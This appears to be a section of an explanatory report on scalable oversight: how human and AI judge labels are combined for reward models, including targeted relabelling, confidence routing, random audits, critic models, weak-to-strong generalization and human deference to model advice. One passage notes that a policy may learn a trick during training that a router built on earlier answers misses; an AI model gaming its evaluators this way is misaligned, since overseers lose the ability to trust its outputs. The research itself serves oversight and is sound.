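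A large positive gap suggests that the label fits a pattern found throughout the data, and a negative gap suggests that it conflicts with that pattern. The researchers automatically reversed the labels with the most negative gaps and sent the pairs with the next most negative gaps to people to label. They retrained the reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, together with the AI labels that looked most reliable. After several cycles on a quarter of the data, the reward model labelled the rest.

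On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, targeted labels for 6% of the pairs (nearly 10,000) raised the reward model's accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On the Reddit summaries, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers also trained a policy on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare its answers from before and after this training.

| Labels used for training | Wins in dialogue | Wins in summaries |
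|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The savings are probably exaggerated, because the researchers altered the "human" labels. They first trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed the ones it disagreed with, 25% for dialogue and 20% for summaries. They did this because human mistakes tend to fall among the same difficult pairs that their method selects. Policies trained on the altered labels scored better than those trained on the originals, but the altered labels were also easier for a reward model to learn, and the method relies on one. In ordinary use, people would make those mistakes on the pairs sent to them, and repeating each label four times would magnify the errors.

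The comparison with random selection is also somewhat unfair, because the researchers mixed in the random labels without using them to estimate GPT-4o's bias, as debiased DPO would.

#### Routing by confidence

The judge's own confidence is a cheaper signal. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, tested it on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. A model with a search engine judged the accuracy of each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. The model was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several crowdworkers.

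On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This took about 1,500 human ratings, an average of 5.5 per sentence, for a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave good results on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones may be smaller.

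A broader test showed almost no gain. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with crowdworkers on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. Routing questions by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four more right answers out of 952. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could have reached only about 78%. The model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence could not identify those questions. Experts might have added much more, since many of the questions call for specialists and the crowdworkers' majority answers were right only half the time.

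### Why some labels must be random

Every router needs a sign that something may be wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that disagreement between judges is an unreliable sign because judges can be confidently wrong together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 of one judge's most confident errors. On 73 of them, the median verdict of three other judges was the same wrong answer. A router that sent people only the cases where this median differed from the first judge's verdict would have caught the other 11.

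A random audit can find faults even in items the judges were confident about. If a fault affects 1% of items, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. The person checking the sample still has to recognise the fault.

Random selection also keeps the statistical correction valid. People who check only disputed items will find many mistakes, and a developer who applied that error rate to every item would overcorrect. But the sample doesn't have to be uniform. Suppose judges split on 2,000 of 10,000 items and agree on the other 8,000. The developer could draw 250 at random from each group, then count each disputed item as 8 and each undisputed one as 32. This puts extra effort where errors are common while still checking items the judges agreed on. Dorner and colleagues tested a similar approach and found that, for the strongest models, adding judge labels still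 rarely more than doubled the value of the human ones.

The audit has to continue as training changes the policy. A sample from the starting model may contain no examples of a trick that the policy learns later, and a router trained on those earlier answers is likely to miss it.

### When people need help to judge

All these methods treat the human label as the standard, but people may be unable to judge a long program or a specialised argument on their own. One response is to have a model point out possible faults. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT to critique code. Jain and colleagues call the result mixed, because the critic outperformed individual people, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. These teams did report fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic, which matters if the critiques are to be used as training data.

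Burns and colleagues, also at OpenAI, studied what happens without such help in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They measured how much of the gap the strong model recovered:

share recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

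Suppose a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on correct labels. The strong model has then recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks when it was trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, using a method that reinforced its own confident answers. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chat answers people would prefer.

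A strong model can do better than its teacher because it already knows a lot about the task, and scattered errors in the labels partly cancel. It is more likely to learn an error that the teacher makes consistently. The analogy with people is therefore weakest where the labels reflect a mistake that many people make, such as approving a program because it passes two simple tests.

Jain and colleagues later studied whether people use a model's help to think or simply adopt its answer, testing ten versions of an assistant on their fact-checking task. People relied on the assistant too much, including when it was wrong, if it displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict. They did better when it displayed only search results and selected quotations. Giving people this evidence on the low-confidence sentences raised the combined system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

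As people gained practice at the task, the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that steered them towards a verdict began to make their work worse. A developer who tests an assistant on new labellers may therefore keep using it after it has become harmful.

In a 2026 study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, people deferred to the model more than they corrected it. On questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, people saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were correct, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the model was wrong. The test had only 122 questions, so the comparison is rough.

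Breaking questions into parts and asking people about the uncertain ones raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions that required a search, but didn't improve it on detecting deception. The researchers suggest this was because the parts concerned the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

Deference can also make the statistical correction too small. In the example at the start of this section, the win rate on the sample was 61% according to the judge and 54% according to people. If people had seen the judge's verdicts first, and this had halved the difference, their figure would have been 57.5%, and the corrected win rate would have been 56.5% instead of 53%. The judge would have appeared more accurate because people had copied some of its errors.

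Earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found that people rely less on a model's advice if they must decide for themselves before seeing it. Recording their decisions both before and after they see the advice also gives the developer an independent label for the correction and a count of how often people changed a right answer to a wrong one.
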